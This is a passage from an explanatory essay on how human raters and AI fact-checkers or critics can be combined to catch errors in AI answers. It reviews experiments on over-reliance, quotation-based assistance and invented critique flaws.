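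A post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues distinguishes this kind of help from "hybridization", which combines the separate judgements of people and an AI, for example by giving each the cases they judge best. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Their AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of usable runs that agreed on the verdict.

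The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual people who did their own online research judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This figure may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

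They then tested which kinds of help improved people's judgements of the 280 difficult sentences. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's work or none of it. For some of these groups, the table shows the share of sentences people judged correctly, or whether that share was higher or lower than in the group without help.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
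|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86%, better | worse |
| Reasoning for two opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

People who saw the quotations without a verdict couldn't copy the AI's answer and had to decide for themselves what they showed. The quotations may also have been useful when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. According to Jain and colleagues, Si and colleagues' fact-checking study likewise found that showing people retrieved text avoided over-reliance.

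Each column mixes true and false sentences, so these figures are not false-acceptance or false-rejection rates and don't show which kind of mistake the quotations prevented.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Quotations raised overall accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023), but this was the only clear overall improvement among nine kinds of help. If none of them worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about one in five. The unassisted figures are also slightly inconsistent. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so 71.3% and 61.5% should average about 67%, not 69.3%.

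In a larger follow-up, 264 people judged difficult sentences with the help of quotations. Their majority votes raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, cutting errors among the 1,918 sentences from about 205 to 167. But practice may explain some of the gain, because people from the earlier experiments could take part, while the unassisted votes came from the first experiment.

Practice probably explains much of that gain. In a later round, people from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%, though those who returned may already have been better raters. With their unassisted votes used for the difficult sentences, the whole system was 90.3% accurate. Quotations no longer improved people's judgements, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse.

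Better help for raters would also leave many errors uncorrected, because the system did not send people the sentences about which the AI was confident. The reported accuracies imply that those sentences contained about 125 of the 167 remaining errors. To find any of these errors, an employer would need to have people check a sample of the AI's confident verdicts.

The DeepMind raters took about four minutes per sentence when they had help, far less than the 20 minutes that Recchia and colleagues' participants spent on research. The kind of question probably matters more than the time spent. A single quotation can settle whether a sentence gives the right date, but a layperson who finds the rule on hearsay still has to work out how it applies to the case. The DeepMind raters who saw only quotations also didn't read an argument for a particular answer first.

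### Critiques and the location of errors

In 2024, OpenAI researchers published work on CriticGPT, an AI critic that reads an answer and describes what is wrong with it. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off between finding more real problems and inventing fewer false ones.

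Invented flaws matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are false, and a critic finds the real flaw in 80% of the false answers but invents a flaw in 20% of the true ones. It produces 40 sound critiques and 190 mistaken ones, so a rater who believed them all would reject nearly five true answers for each false one. The rater has to judge the critiques too, which may be as hard as judging the answers.

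An experiment that records only whether people reject a false answer can't show whether a critique helped them find the error, because they might have guessed or objected to a flaw that wasn't there. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides test material that researchers can use to tell these cases apart. It contains correct and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. Experts have marked or described the error in most of the flawed solutions, and in some sets they have judged every sentence.

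Suppose two groups each reject 60% of the false answers, but one group names the real error in 55% of the false answers and the other in only 20%. Both would get the same ordinary accuracy score, although the second group mostly rejects answers for the wrong reasons and would probably do worse if the errors changed.

Recchia and colleagues used the material to test AI models, mostly from late 2024 and 2025. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as several other models at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the error. On medical exam questions that earlier models had got wrong, the best model named the error in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for the only clinician in the comparison. Another AI model decided whether each description of an error matched the experts' description.

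The best models identified between 82% and 87% of the errors in flawed sentences in law, surgery and Lojban, the fields in which Recchia and colleagues tested people's research. These figures aren't comparable with the 39% of GPT-4's suggestions that experts found useful, because finding an error is a different task from suggesting what to research. Still, they suggest that a newer assistant could direct people to the right place more often.

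Models did much worse when an argument reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. In a set of arguments about computer programs, the best model identified the faulty reasoning in 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 26%. The phrase "basilar ganglia" is similar in one respect, because correcting the name doesn't change the report's conclusion. A critic that mainly looks for errors affecting the conclusion could miss it.

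### Answering before or after seeing the model's answer

Committing to their own answer first might reduce people's over-reliance on a model. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence for this. But a first answer gives little protection if it is a guess. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' main study gave an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, but researched the question only afterwards. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment also answered first, and many still gave up a correct answer after a short conversation.

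A person's first answer is more useful when they have researched the question, because a disagreement with the model then shows where one of them must be wrong. Suppose a rater working alone is right on 73% of two-choice questions, the same rate as the people who researched without AI, and the model is right on 75%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 61.5% of the questions, and 89% of the answers they agree on are right. When they disagree, the model is right only slightly more than half the time.

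An employer could send the cases where the rater and the model disagree to an expert. If the expert gets 95% of them right, overall accuracy rises to about 91%. But if the rater sees the model's answer first and always copies it, there are no disagreements to send, and accuracy stays at 75%.

| | Rater researches first | Rater copies the model |
|---|---|---|
| False answers the rater accepts | 27% | 100% |
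| True answers the rater rejects | 27% | 0% |
| Questions sent to the expert | 38.5% | none |
| Final accuracy | about 91% | 75% |

The gain would be smaller in practice, since questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. Employers would also have to pay for the research and for an expert to review more than a third of the questions. None of the comparisons by Recchia and colleagues tests how much it matters whether people research a question before or after they see the model's answer. A direct test would randomly assign people to one order or the other and give both groups the same amount of time.

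This approach works best for questions with short answers. With a long report, a rater could at least record the main findings first. For example, a neurologist could look at a scan and write down which structures are damaged before opening the AI's report.
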